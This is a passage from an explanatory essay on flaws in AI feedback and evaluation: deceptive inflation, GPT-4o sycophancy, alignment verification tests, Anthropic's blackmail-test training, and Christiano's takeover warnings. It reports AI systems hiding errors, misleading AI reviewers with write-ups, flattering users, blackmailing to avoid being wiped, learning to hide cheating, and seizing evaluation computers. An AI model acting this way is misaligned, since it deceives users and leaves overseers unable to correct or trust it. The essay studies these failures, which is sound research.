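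They proved that, in their model, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, assuming that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The result also covers DPO, since removing the reward model doesn't change what the evaluator saw.

A learning algorithm could correct for the evaluator's limited view if it had an accurate description of what the evaluator saw and believed. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version with this description found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. This version failed when the feedback did not contain the missing information. In the first installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so no comparison can show how the user would value the two cases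 separately.

It is also hard to know what people believe, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every file on a computer. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values, but their proof covers only cases where the feedback leaves no ambiguity. Developers could instead add a few thorough inspections to many quick ones, or let evaluators question the agent, which requires some way to check its answers.

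Better inspection tools don't always solve the problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups convinced AI reviewers that they had achieved something when they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that kind of cheating. The reviewers' ratings sometimes correlated surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated and exaggerated got less done. These are one author's observations rather than a controlled experiment, but they match what Lang and colleagues' theory predicts when a reviewer relies on the agent's own account.

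### Approval as a reward

People can also reward the wrong thing even when they can see the whole reply. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

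The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. Training favours the flattering reply once users' ratings have more than 43% of the weight in the total reward. Collecting more ratings would make both averages more precise but wouldn't change which reply training favours.

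OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they also relied on users' reactions. Before the release, OpenAI had a small number of users try the new model and measured their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm this, and it released the update because the users seemed to like it. It later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

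This behaviour clearly missed a stated goal, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The evidence on the cause is weaker. Several changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

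In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users rate advice when they read it, before they know how it will turn out, so flattery is partly another case of judging on incomplete information. Waiting for the outcome would help, but it would delay the feedback and make it harder to tell which reply caused the outcome.

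### A driving test for agents

OpenAI's user tests measured approval, which the training had also rewarded. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a test of whether an agent's behaviour matches a person's goal. They compared such a test to a driving test, in which a few well-chosen tasks show whether someone can drive safely.

Let V*(s) be the most reward, by the person's standards, that any policy could expect from situation s, and let V^π(s) be what the agent's policy can expect. The agent is aligned to within ε if

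V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε in every situation s

and exactly aligned if ε is zero. The aim is to find the shortest test that agents pass if they meet this condition and fail if they don't, within chosen error rates.

A very short test is possible under strong assumptions. The agent must always act to maximise some reward function, and that function must be a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. Suppose a household robot cares only about minutes spent and mugs broken. Its owner counts each minute as a cost of 1 and each broken mug as a cost of 10. The robot's own costs, t per minute and b per mug, are unknown. If the house presents only three decisions, the robot will make them as the owner would if it meets these conditions:

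| Decision | Owner's choice | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Carry mugs one at a time (6 minutes) or together (2 minutes, one breaks) | One at a time | b > 4t |
| Spend 20 minutes saving one mug, or let it break | Let it break | b < 20t |
| Spend 3 minutes wrapping a mug, or let it break | Wrap it | b > 3t |

Any robot that meets the first two conditions also meets the third, so the owner needs to ask only two questions, one for each of the first two conditions, about which option the robot strictly prefers. The answers don't reveal the exact values of b and t, but the owner doesn't need them, because a robot with b = 5t and one with b = 15t would behave identically in this house. Checking whether an agent is good enough can therefore take far fewer questions than learning its whole reward function.

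Brown and colleagues also proved that, if the tester can design the test environments, observing an agent's policy in just two of them can verify its alignment across an infinite family of environments. The proof assumes that the agent has one fixed reward function and maximises it everywhere, so it may not solve the problem of the two kitchens.

Testers don't have that assurance with large neural networks. A language model trained on a reward doesn't necessarily maximise that reward, or any other single reward, in every situation. Its internal features aren't a known list like minutes and mugs. A tester could ask the model which outcome it prefers, but the answer is only more behaviour, and the model may act differently when it has tools and a task.

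Testers can also watch what the model does. Brown and colleagues showed that observing actions alone can't establish exact alignment, and that even approximate confidence may require repeated tests in every situation. A model that does something harmful once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the result applies only to situations like the ones tested.

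### Training on the test or on the reasons

Developers who find a failure in a test can train the model on similar cases, but a good result on that test may then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their tests put a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model learns from company emails that its operators plan to wipe it, and that the person in charge is having an affair.

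Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers gave it different kinds of further training:

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same dilemmas, with replies that discuss ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
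| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour without much ethical reasoning helped little, even though every one showed the model resisting a temptation much like those in the tests. The advice examples resembled the tests far less, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that was about dilemmas like those in the tests.

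The benefits of training on advice also extended further. Training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of those audits. Anthropic had trained an earlier product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like cases. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can make problems harder to detect without removing them.

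The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. In the last step of preparing the examples, a model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The researchers had also tried selecting good examples of behaviour in the test-like dilemmas with their reward model. This worked even worse than the selection that led to the 15% rate, and they believe the reward model judged such unfamiliar cases poorly.

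They then trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on both cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's training to avoid harm used conversations without tools, while the tests gave the model tools and a task to carry out. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations brought a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed to use them. As in the example of the two kitchens, the labels came from one setting and the agent had to act in another.

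The experiments mostly used two sizes of model from one company, and the researchers can't fully explain the results. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from early experiments in which a model read documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before its final stages of training. Which kind it read made little difference to its behaviour in realistic conversations and tasks. The bad examples did have effects in situations similar to those in the documents, but these tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, but OpenAI's show that written examples don't reliably affect a model's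 later behaviour.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written at Anthropic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) similarly writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies the network's internals partly because observing the model from outside is becoming less informative. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

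### Learning to game the grading

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, gave a much stronger warning in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents and summarises the lectures. Christiano argues that training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

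Ordinary reward maximisation can produce this effect. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, while cheating earns 1 if nobody notices. The graders catch obvious cheating half the time and well-hidden cheating 10% of the time:

| Behaviour | Average reward without a penalty | Average reward if caught cheating earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Obvious cheating | 1 | 0 |
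| Well-hidden cheating | 1 | 0.8 |

The penalty eliminates obvious cheating and leaves hidden cheating as the best strategy. For honest work to be the better strategy, the graders would have to catch more than 20% of hidden cheating, or the penalty would have to be more than three times as large. Either change works only until the agent finds a better way to hide its cheating, because training can only discourage what the graders notice, as with the hidden installation errors.

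Christiano thinks this conflict could escalate, and sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". One piece of evidence is a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. According to the summary of the lectures, the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take full control.

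The forecast of a takeover is much less certain than the mechanism. Christiano says that no quantitative model or comparable past event can supply a probability, so any number is a personal judgement. A takeover would also require agents with wider ambitions and the ability to defeat human institutions, and agents that cheat on tests don't necessarily have either.

In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano also calls RLHF "extremely difficult to scale" and says it will "probably break down at some point" as models improve. Large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so developers will have to rely on AI systems to review the work of other AI systems. The misleading write-ups that Redwood Research described had got past AI reviewers.
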